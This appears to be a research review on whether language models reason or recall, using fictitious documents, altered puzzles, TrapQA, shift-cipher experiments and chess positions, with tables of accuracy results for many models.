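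Some questions only required finding a fact in the document, while others needed arithmetic, reasoning about time, or non-numerical reasoning. For example, one fictitious document describes the liberation of a country called Velanthor in 1938 and the creation of its present government in 1949, and one question is how many years passed between them. For each type of question, the researchers wrote one whose answer changed with the replacements, one whose answer stayed the same, and one that the document did not answer.

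| Model | Arithmetic | Time | Non-numerical | Finding a fact | Real-world answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.4 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 4.0 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.7 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
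| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.3 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

*Drop in accuracy from real to fictitious documents, in percentage points, on questions whose answers changed, from Tighidet and colleagues. The last column is the average percentage of failures, on the three reasoning types, in which the model gave the answer for the real document.*

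All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points with the three reasoning types combined. All of these drops were statistically significant. For most models, the drop was largest on non-numerical questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that these questions follow less regular patterns than arithmetic or dates and so give a model less to match. However, several models lost about as much when they only had to find a fact. Familiar names and dates seem to help models read and extract information as well as reason with it.

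The fictitious documents may be harder to read, which may contribute to the drop in scores but probably doesn't explain most of it. Invented names are unusual strings, and keeping track of them may take more effort. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect similar drops on questions whose answers stayed the same. Changes on those questions ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a significant loss.

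### Familiarity without the old answer

When the models failed on a fictitious document, they rarely gave the real-world answer (last column of the table). If they had been recalling facts about the real topics, as the accuracy scores alone might suggest, they should have given that answer often. It was also rare when the models only had to find a fact, where the real-world answer is a single stored fact and should be easiest to recall.

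The published rates make real-world answers look rarer among the failures than they were. In a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the percentage of each question's failures that gave the real-world answer, then averaged over all questions, counting those without failures as zero. The main results are consistent with the same method. Under that method, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.0 percent over 300 questions with ten versions each could mean 6 to 60 of its 325 failures, or 2 to 19 percent. The upper limits for the other models are lower, so at least four out of five wrong answers were something other than the real-world answer.

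Changing the names might also have removed the cue that triggers recall. To test this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2 to 3 percent in the four models tested. They also checked whether OLMo 3 7B Think lost more accuracy on documents whose names appeared more often in its training data, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, with an interval that included zero).

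So familiarity helps these models, but mostly without supplying the final answer, even though the drop alone would have looked like evidence of recall. How familiarity helps is unclear. Models may recall individual facts and use them in a calculation. Suppose a real program ran from 1961 to 1972 and the fictitious version runs from 1958 to 1974. The real-world answer is 11 years and the correct one is 16. A model that remembers 1961 but reads 1974 will answer 13, which will not count as recall because it doesn't match the real-world answer. Another possibility is that memory prevents mistakes by confirming what a model reads in a real document.

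Some matches with the real-world answer will also be coincidences. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) reports how often a model gave the original program's output for an altered version, and how often it made the reverse mistake of giving the altered program's output for the original. A model is unlikely to have memorized the output of a newly altered program, so the reverse mistake shows how often the two outputs get confused for reasons other than memorization.

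Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents with only some of the details replaced, which mixed real and false facts about the same topic. Six of the seven models tested this way were least accurate with 50 to 80 percent of the details replaced, and slightly more accurate with all of them replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7 percent on the original documents to 91.9 percent with 80 percent of the details replaced, then rose to 92.3 percent with all of them replaced. Conflict between the document and the model's stored knowledge could explain this pattern, but every recovery was less than one percentage point and could be noise.

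More reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar documents. GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for reasoning effort:

| Effort | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3 | 89.9 | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7 | 88.3 | 4.4 |

*Accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B in percent, from Tighidet and colleagues. The differences between the gaps are not statistically significant.*

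OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes a chain of thought, scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct version on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so the gap between real and fictitious documents did not shrink.

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tried to restrict the models' use of memory rather than change the texts. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six collections of questions about characters in stories. When they limited exact recall, accuracy fell by up to 45.2 percent. When they only encouraged the models to recall what was relevant, the models maintained their performance. The 45.2 percent figure is hard to compare with MemoReason's, because understanding a story legitimately requires background knowledge, and a strict limit on memory may suppress some of that knowledge too.

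### Puzzles whose old answers do return

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial while keeping the wording similar. As an invented example, the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river could be changed so that the boat has room for all three. Every model did better on the original puzzles than on the trivial versions, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Some of the wrong answers followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

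*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models solved nearly all the originals, but on the altered versions they often reproduced solutions that no longer fit. In *The Riddle Riddle*, nine models averaged 84.9 percent on real riddles and 50.7 percent on similar questions altered to remove the trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treated the altered questions as straightforward, but every other model answered more than a third of them as if they still had a trick.

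The difference from MemoReason probably arises because famous puzzles appear on many websites with their solutions, while the MemoReason questions were new. Even if a model had memorized every fact in an article, it had probably never seen that question with its answer. Models seem most likely to recall whole answers when the question and answer have often appeared together.

### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

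Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a strong association can lead a model to the wrong answer even when it knows the facts that rule that answer out. Their test set, TrapQA, has two parts. The first contains 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then adds a constraint that rules one out. For example, one question describes a prominent theoretical physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Edward Witten rather than Albert Einstein.

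In separate conversations, the researchers tested knowledge of the decisive fact with two yes-or-no probes, asking whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein seems to know the fact without using it.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Errors when both probes were right | Errors when at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
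| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 6.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 6.3 | 37.2 |

*Error rates in percent when the prompt gave only the two names and the question, from Hu and colleagues.*

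Between 36 and 80 percent of each model's errors came on questions where it had answered both probes correctly. The models could compare the candidates when the prompt included the facts. When the researchers added both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and their error rate was at most 3.4 percent in the other two.

The probes may overstate what the models know, because a model that knows one fact and guesses the other will pass both half the time. Claude with low reasoning got exactly one probe right on 23 percent of the questions, so lucky guesses could account for many of its apparent failures to use what it knows. This is less of a problem for Gemini, which with low reasoning got exactly one probe right on only 84 questions. A similar number of lucky passes would explain about 16 of its 57 errors on questions where it got both probes right.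 But Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

In TrapQA, more reasoning greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. In MemoReason, more reasoning did not close the gap for the model tested. A chain of thought may help more in TrapQA because the model can write down the decisive fact and check each candidate against it.

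The second part of TrapQA contains 500 everyday choices in which the prompt provides the constraint. The motivating example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Short distances usually suggest walking, but the car has to get there too. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6 percent of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 percent, Claude on 16.2 percent and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4 percent. This report attributes these errors to a shortcut, which does not require recalling a particular question. Some scenarios are terse, though, and without human scores it is hard to tell how many errors reflect unclear wording.

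### The probability-ratio result and its main assumption

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model. In this model, a prompt z activates a key k, meaning a cue such as "50 meters", and the key calls up a task t, meaning an association or procedure such as choosing to walk for short distances. The probability of an answer y is a sum over all such pairs:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

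Let π(k, t) be how often a pair occurs in the pretraining corpus. The correct pair (k\*, t\*) leads to the correct answer y\*, and a more frequent shortcut pair (kₛ, tₛ) leads to the wrong answer yₛ. Under their assumptions, Hu and colleagues show that approximately

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≥ 1

The first factor compares the frequencies of the two pairs, and the second compares how reliably each leads to its answer. If the shortcut pair is 50 times as frequent and both are equally reliable, the wrong answer is about 50 times as likely as the right one.

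Much of this conclusion comes from one assumption. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two keys after reading the prompt are

P(kₛ | z) / P(k\* | z) = [π(kₛ) / π(k\*)] × [P(z | kₛ) / P(z | k\*)]

The last factor is the evidence in the prompt. Hu and colleagues set it to 1, so the prompt does not shift belief between the two candidates, and they make the same assumption about the tasks. They also define the shortcut as the more frequent pair and assume it is at least as reliable as the correct one. Because the decisive constraint cannot count as evidence under these assumptions, the more frequent pair is necessarily favored.

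Suppose the prior odds favor Einstein over Witten by 50 to 1. A solver that knows about Einstein's Nobel Prize might consider the description 1,000 times less probable if it is about Einstein than if it is about Witten. The odds then become 50 to 1,000, so Witten is 20 times as probable as Einstein. Under the assumption, the odds stay at 50 to 1 in Einstein's favor.

TrapQA's results suggest that prompts do shift belief. Every model made fewer errors when it correctly answered both probes about the facts the constraint refers to. Knowing those facts should make little difference if the constraint had no effect. With high reasoning, Claude's error rate was 2.6 percent when it answered both probes correctly and 28.9 percent when it got at least one wrong. The questions in these two groups may also differ in difficulty, but in all eight settings, missing the fact that rules out the wrong candidate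 increased errors more than missing the fact about the right one. We would expect this if the models were using the constraint to eliminate a candidate.

The results also contradict a simple version of the frequency explanation, in which models err by favoring the more famous candidate. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3 percent of the questions, as measured by the length, views and external links of the candidates' Wikipedia pages, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2 percent of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5 percent otherwise. Models may know more about famous scientists, which would make them easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues argue that what matters is how often a specific association appears, such as a scientist with an award, rather than general fame. This is plausible,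 but Hu and colleagues could not count such associations because the models' training data are not public.

A more direct test would reverse only the constraint, so that the person described did receive the prize. If the constraint had no effect on the model's answer, the model would choose the same scientist both times and get exactly one of the two questions right. The share of pairs with both answers correct would show how much the model uses the constraint.

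In an appendix, Hu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the prompt multiply or divide each pair's weight by up to a factor of B. The shortcut pairs keep at least 1/B² of their original advantage. If that advantage is 50 and B = 5, at least 50/25 = 2 remains, so the shortcut still wins. If B = 10, the lower bound is 50/100 = 0.5, so either answer could win. The explanation therefore depends on how strongly a model responds to the constraint, and B should be very large for a model that knows Einstein won the prize and uses that fact.

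## Comparing common and rare versions of the same task

Researchers can avoid the conflict between new and familiar rules in counterfactual tasks by comparing two versions of a task that differ mainly in how often they appear in text. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. Hardly anyone uses a shift of 12, although a person who can decode rot-13 can also decode it.

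McCoy and colleagues made comparisons like this in 2023, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added three more models. The scores are now out of date, but later studies still use the argument and many of the tests.

### Why probability could affect a task with one right answer

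Decoding a cipher is deterministic, meaning that each coded message has exactly one correct answer. It should make no difference whether that answer is a common sentence or a string of nonsense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model, and they used Bayes' rule to explain why:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible decoding. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the coded message if that decoding were the original. The second, the prior, is the probability of the decoding as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every decoding except the right one, so the prior has no effect. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some wrong decodings a small positive likelihood, and a high prior can make up for that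 low likelihood.

One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model reads the code well enough that "bjy" is 100 times as probable if the original word was "owl" as if it was "own". Suppose also that, after "a bridge of their", the word "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl". The odds of "owl" against "own" are then

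100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100

so the model answers "own" with a probability of about 99 percent, even though the evidence correctly favors "owl". If the model had read the code more reliably, with a likelihood ratio of a million, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favor of "owl". GPT-4 did in fact answer "own".

The argument gives three predictions. Accuracy should be higher when the correct output is probable text. It should also be higher on common tasks, because a model that has seen more examples of a task will estimate the likelihood better. Input probability should matter less often, because a model that has learned a procedure can usually apply it to new inputs. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network computes a prior and a likelihood. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes their approach as an analysis at the computational level,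 which starts from the problem a system has to solve and leaves open how the system solves it.

The three effects differ in how strongly they support recall. A model that turns "owl" into "own" has probably never seen the encoded sentence. It has decoded most of the letters and filled in the rest from a common phrase, which combines inference from the code with recall of familiar wording. An effect of task frequency could come from stored answers or from a better-practiced procedure. An effect of input probability is more direct evidence of recall, because a general procedure should work about equally well on common and rare inputs.

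### GPT-4's scores on matched pairs

McCoy and colleagues varied output probability by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and shuffling the result. This gave low-probability sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To find out how common each version of a task was, they counted examples in C4, a large public collection of web text. Rot-13 was more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

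| What differs | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 | 51 | Under 3 |
| Task | Writing Pig Latin | Usual ending, -ay | Invented ending, -uv | 39 | 13 |
| Task | Applying a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Task | Forming an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76 | 3 |
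| Task | Sorting words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80 | 32 |
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | News sentence | Shuffled words | 51 | 13 |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | News sentence | Shuffled words | 97 | 53 |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | News sentence | Shuffled words | 83 | 28 |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | News sentence | Shuffled words | 21 | 11 |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned | Rarely mentioned | 99 | 23 |

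*Percentage of correct answers, from McCoy and colleagues. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray".*

The first linear function converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its inputs and outputs often appear together in text. The second has no particular use. For an input of 328, the first function gives 590.4 + 32 = 622.4, which GPT-4 got right. The second gives 459.2 + 31 = 490.2, but GPT-4 answered 457.6.

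Even very small differences between tasks affected accuracy. Versions of Pig Latin vary in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these versions, respectively, in the Pile, another public text collection. GPT-4's accuracy in writing them ranged from 23 to 42 percent and tended to be higher for the more common versions. Output probability had a similar effect on counting. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30 but only 17 percent when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

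GPT-4's mistakes also fit the Bayesian account, in which a model that can extract almost nothing from the code must rely on its prior. With rot-13, GPT-4's wrong answers were an average of 3.4 character edits from the correct sentence. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

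In a more targeted test, the researchers replaced one word in each news sentence with a similar but unlikely one, as in "a bridge of their owl". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. Difficulty alone would not explain why the errors so often restored the familiar wording, though it would explain why there were errors.

Input probability had little effect on most tasks. For GPT-4, it made no significant difference to reversing lists, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms, which suggests that GPT-4 was using procedures that also worked on unfamiliar material. We would expect the large effect on birthdays from pure recall, because nobody can compute a birthday from a name. Encoding in rot-13 falls between these cases, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have memorized the coded forms of some common words instead of fully learning the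 rule.

### How well matched are the pairs?

To keep difficulty about equal, McCoy and colleagues used the same sentences for every shift, stated the shift in the prompt and included an example. Their statistical tests generally controlled for the length and probability of the input and output. The two linear functions give different outputs for the same inputs, so they also ran a version with the same outputs. In that version, GPT-4 scored 44 percent on the temperature function and again 0 on the other.

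The smallest shifts provide the best evidence against difficulty as the explanation. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 cannot be much harder than both of its neighbors, but it is much rarer in text, since 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea and Julius Caesar used 3. Sorting in reverse is not difficult in itself either. GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, and the two orders are about equally common for numbers.

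Rot-13 also allows a comparison in which the operation is exactly the same. Encoding and decoding are one function because 13 is half of 26, so moving a letter 13 places forward or backward gives the same result. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the output was an English sentence, but only 21 percent when it was encoded text. This is strong evidence that the output text affects accuracy, although encoded text usually splits into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

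Rot-13 and a shift of 12 are less well matched than they look, because a model that moves letters in the wrong direction still decodes rot-13 correctly. With a shift of 12, the same mistake leaves every letter two places off. This difference could account for some of rot-13's advantage, but not for the high scores on shifts of 1 and 3, where moving the wrong way also gives a wrong answer.

The acronym pair is probably the least well matched. A model receives words as tokens, not letters, so finding the second letter may take an extra step. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 test words correctly, but some letter positions may still be harder for it to pick out than others.

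The temperature function is better for separating recall from inference. In a further test, the researchers used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8 percent of the temperature pairs in a sample of web text. GPT-4 still did significantly better when the prompt mentioned that the function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It had probably not memorized many of these answers, though the researchers could not rule that out. More likely, it had learned a procedure that it used more reliably in the context where it had learned it. But adding a sentence with no useful information also improved accuracy, though by less, so part of the effect was general sensitivity to wording.

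### Separating the causes of a cipher score

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer without a chain of thought. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied how models perform when they decode one letter at a time. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter words of exactly two tokens each. They sorted the words into five groups by probability, from real words such as "shrines" to strings such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 shifts.

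GPT-4 got almost everything wrong at most shifts without a chain of thought, and averaged 32 percent accuracy with one. It was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced letters with numbers, so that the task became subtracting a fixed amount and wrapping around. GPT-4 could therefore do the underlying arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four processes that could produce the answers, each with its own pattern of scores.

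| Process | Expected pattern | GPT-4 with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Exact use of the rule | 100 percent at every shift | 32 percent on average |
| Step-by-step reasoning with random errors | Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises | Fell from a shift of 1 to 12, and recovered at the highest shifts |
| Memorization of common ciphers | Higher accuracy at common shifts, above all 13 | A peak at 13 |
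| Preference for probable outputs | Higher accuracy on probable words | 70 percent on the most probable words and 26 percent on the least, at a shift of 13 |

The recovery at high shifts makes sense because a model can decode in either direction, so it can undo a shift of 25 by moving back 25 places or forward 1. For a shift of k, the shorter route has min(k, 26 − k) steps. If a model taking the shorter route gets each one-place step right 99 percent of the time, and every step in a seven-letter word has to be right, it will decode 93 percent of words with a shift of 1 or 25, 75 percent with a shift of 4, 43 percent with a shift of 12 and 40 percent with a shift of 13. Errors in reasoning would therefore make accuracy lowest at a shift of 13, where memorization would make it highest.

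To test all the factors together, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ log P(input) + b₂ log P(output) + b₃ f(k) + b₄ k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k)

Here f(k) is how often shift k appears in C4, and the probabilities come from GPT-2, an older language model. A significant b₂ indicates an effect of output probability, b₃ an effect of memorization, and b₅ an effect of errors that accumulate over steps. The other two terms are controls. All the coefficients except the one for input probability were significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

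The p-value for memorization overstates the evidence because the regression covers thousands of answers but only 25 shifts, just three of which are common. Many answers at the same shift, like variants of one word problem, are not independent evidence about the effect of frequency. A shift of 1 is both common and easy, so the case for memorization depends mostly on the peak at 13.

The peak has another possible explanation. At shifts of 20 to 23, many of the letters in GPT-4's chains were those it would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. At 13, that mistake does no harm. Prabhakar and colleagues did not include this in the regression, but their comparison of written steps with final answers helps to separate the two explanations:

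| Words | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Most probable | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Least probable | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Least probable | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

*Number of words out of 100, from Prabhakar and colleagues. The steps are right if the decoded letters spell the correct word.*

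For the most probable words, GPT-4 wrote a fully correct chain 26 times with a shift of 4 but only 16 times with a shift of 13, as the error account predicts. Yet it gave the right final answer 53 times with a shift of 4 and 70 times with a shift of 13. The advantage of rot-13 therefore arose when GPT-4 turned the letters into an answer. If it had come from mistakes of direction being harmless at 13, the steps would have been more accurate there. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, for rot-13, GPT-4 could also go directly from the coded word to a memorized answer. Its faulty chains at 13 may also have had fewer wrong letters, which would make them easier to repair.

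Output probability also affects whether a model's final answer matches its reasoning steps. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, a model may write "STAY" as its answer, which corrects the error if Z was a mistake but introduces one if the word really was "STAZ". With a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the right answer after 34 of 74 faulty chains for the most probable words, but after only 1 of 79 for the least probable. After correct chains, it gave a wrong answer in 7 of 26 cases for the most probable words and 14 of 21 for the least probable.

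These two shifts may not be typical. Prabhakar and colleagues also write that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its chains, whereas here the final answers were more accurate when the words were probable.

The written letters still mattered. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level without a chain of thought. GPT-4's answer thus seems to depend on the written letters, the probability of the resulting word and, for rot-13, possibly a memorized answer. Prabhakar and colleagues call this a noisy version of genuine reasoning, a description that fits the data better than pure recall or pure inference.

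### Knowing the alphabet table and not using it

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran similar tests on GPT-4o, with 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings before giving the decoded text when the format was left open.

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 28 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 |
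| 9 | 68 | 32 |

*Percentage of texts that GPT-4o decoded without any error, from Musawi and Lu.*

The common shift of 3 helped only with English words. If more practice had given GPT-4o a better procedure for that shift, the procedure should also have helped with nonsense words. Musawi and Lu conclude that the model had probably memorized the coded forms of some words. A drop from 100 to 28 percent is too large to be chance, though with 25 texts in each cell, differences of about 10 points could be. They also argue that nonsense is no harder to decode, which is true for someone working letter by letter. But nonsense words tend to split into less familiar tokens, and the study did not control for that as Prabhakar and colleagues did.

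In another condition, the prompt asked for a complete table of letter substitutions followed by the answer. Every valid table that GPT-4o produced was correct. But when it encoded or decoded English texts in this format, it got 80 percent right with a shift of 3, 10 percent with a shift of 6 and 2 percent with a shift of 9. GPT-4o often failed to apply the right rule to an uncommon cipher even when the rule was in the prompt or its own output, much as models in the TrapQA results knew the decisive fact but didn't use it.

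### o1 and ceiling effects

These models had little or no training in long chains of thought. If the effects come from next-word prediction, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems might weaken them. In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the original tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

Task frequency had a weaker effect on o1-preview. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five task pairs, which covered ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear functions and sorting. On acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 76 percent on the common version and 3 percent on the rare one, while o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 percent. A model that relied on recall of the common version could not score this well on the rare one, so o1-preview must have had a procedure that also worked for acronyms built from second letters.

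Near-perfect scores can hide a difference between the common and rare versions, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose the rare version doubles a model's error rate. A test of 100 questions will probably detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent. But if the rate rises from 0.5 to 1 percent, the model will make about one error or none on either version, which is too few to reveal the difference.

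McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter of each word was usually enough to place it, so they used words that all began with "i". On this version, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they used less probable sentences. With ordinary sentences, o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but with improbable ones it did better with 13. The Bayesian argument predicts this interaction, because the prior compensates for a poorly learned cipher only when the correct sentence is probable. Otherwise, the model has to depend on the cipher itself.

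Output probability still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable, and accuracy also rose with probability for Pig Latin, reversing lists and swapping articles with the preceding word. Some of these errors may reflect reasonable doubt, since a person who decoded a message as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" might also suspect a mistake and try to fix it. But the instructions asked for the original text, and a careful solver could check the letters again and keep the odd result. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because the model favors probable text as it writes each step, or because it favors lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible answer.

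They used the length of the chain of thought as a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI did not show users o1-preview's chain of thought but did report the number of tokens. On ciphers and acronyms, the model used far more tokens for the rare version, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three pairs, token use was similar for both versions. The model also tended to use more tokens when the correct output was improbable.

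Token counts are somewhat like reaction times in psychology. They can show a difference between tasks even when accuracy is at its ceiling on both, but they do not identify the cause. If the chain for rot-13 is short, the model may have recalled whole words, applied a well-practiced procedure in fewer steps, or checked its work less. A longer chain for a shift of 12 is consistent with inference that takes more effort. Without the text of the chain, the researchers could not distinguish these possibilities.

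### Later reasoning models

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) provides a partial replication, though its purpose was to test a way of generating instructions for language models. One of its tests used the most probable words from Prabhakar and colleagues' collection with all 25 shifts. The table shows the results when models were given only a short description of the task and no worked examples.

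| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 97.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4 |

*Percentage of words decoded correctly across all 25 shifts, from Chen and colleagues. The last four rows are reasoning models.*

The overall score limits how large any effect of task frequency could be. With 25 words per shift, o3-mini at high effort made 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 were on the 22 uncommon shifts, it would have decoded 98.2 percent of those words correctly, so its average accuracy on uncommon shifts can be at most 2 points lower than on common ones. At low effort it made 40 errors, so the gap could be up to about 7 points. In 2023, GPT-4 scored under 3 percent on every uncommon shift, though it was decoding whole sentences without a chain of thought.

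Better instructions also helped some of the other models. When a model first wrote general instructions based on three coded words, without their solutions, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 44.2 to 61.4 percent and GPT-4o's from 79.5 to 84.8 percent. The gains tended to be larger at less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. The instructions contained no answers to the test words, so these models must have been able to do more inference on rare ciphers than their first scores showed.

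For simple ciphers with ordinary words, training in reasoning has nearly eliminated the advantage of common versions over rare ones. The effect of output probability is less clear, because Chen and colleagues tested only probable words, on which o1-preview had also done well. *CipherBank* (2025) reports high error rates in decoding names from two harder ciphers. This would fit an effect of output probability, since context gives little help with a name, but the difficulty of the ciphers could also explain it. The 47 percent figure for improbable sentences comes from a 2024 model and is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

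Models that can run code need a different test. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could write and execute a program. A program that subtracts k from each letter's position works equally well for shifts of 12 and 13, and for meaningful and meaningless text. A high score would show that the model can write the right program, possibly by recalling a standard example, but would be little evidence of whether it can decode an uncommon cipher step by step.

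## Chess positions from well known to never seen

Chess offers a finer scale of familiarity than a pair of common and rare ciphers, and its rules are the same in every position. Every game starts from the same position, and players have repeated and discussed the popular openings many thousands of times. But there are around 10⁴³ possible positions by a classic estimate, so games often reach unrecorded ones after a few moves. A researcher can therefore estimate how familiar a position is without access to a model's training data.

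### Three grades of position

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. For the second set, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. These positions are new but still look like positions from early in a game. For the third set, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and kept only the boards that passed basic validity checks. Hardly any of these boards could arise in a game between humans.

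Each model received the position as a line of text in a standard notation called FEN, which lists the pieces row by row and gives the number of empty squares between them. It had to reply with one move and a short reason. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then scored the move by its centipawn loss:

loss = min(max(0, value before the move − value after it), 1,000)

The values are in hundredths of a pawn, from the point of view of the player who moves. If a player is ahead by half a pawn (+50) and makes a move that leaves them two and a half pawns behind (−250), the loss is 300. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

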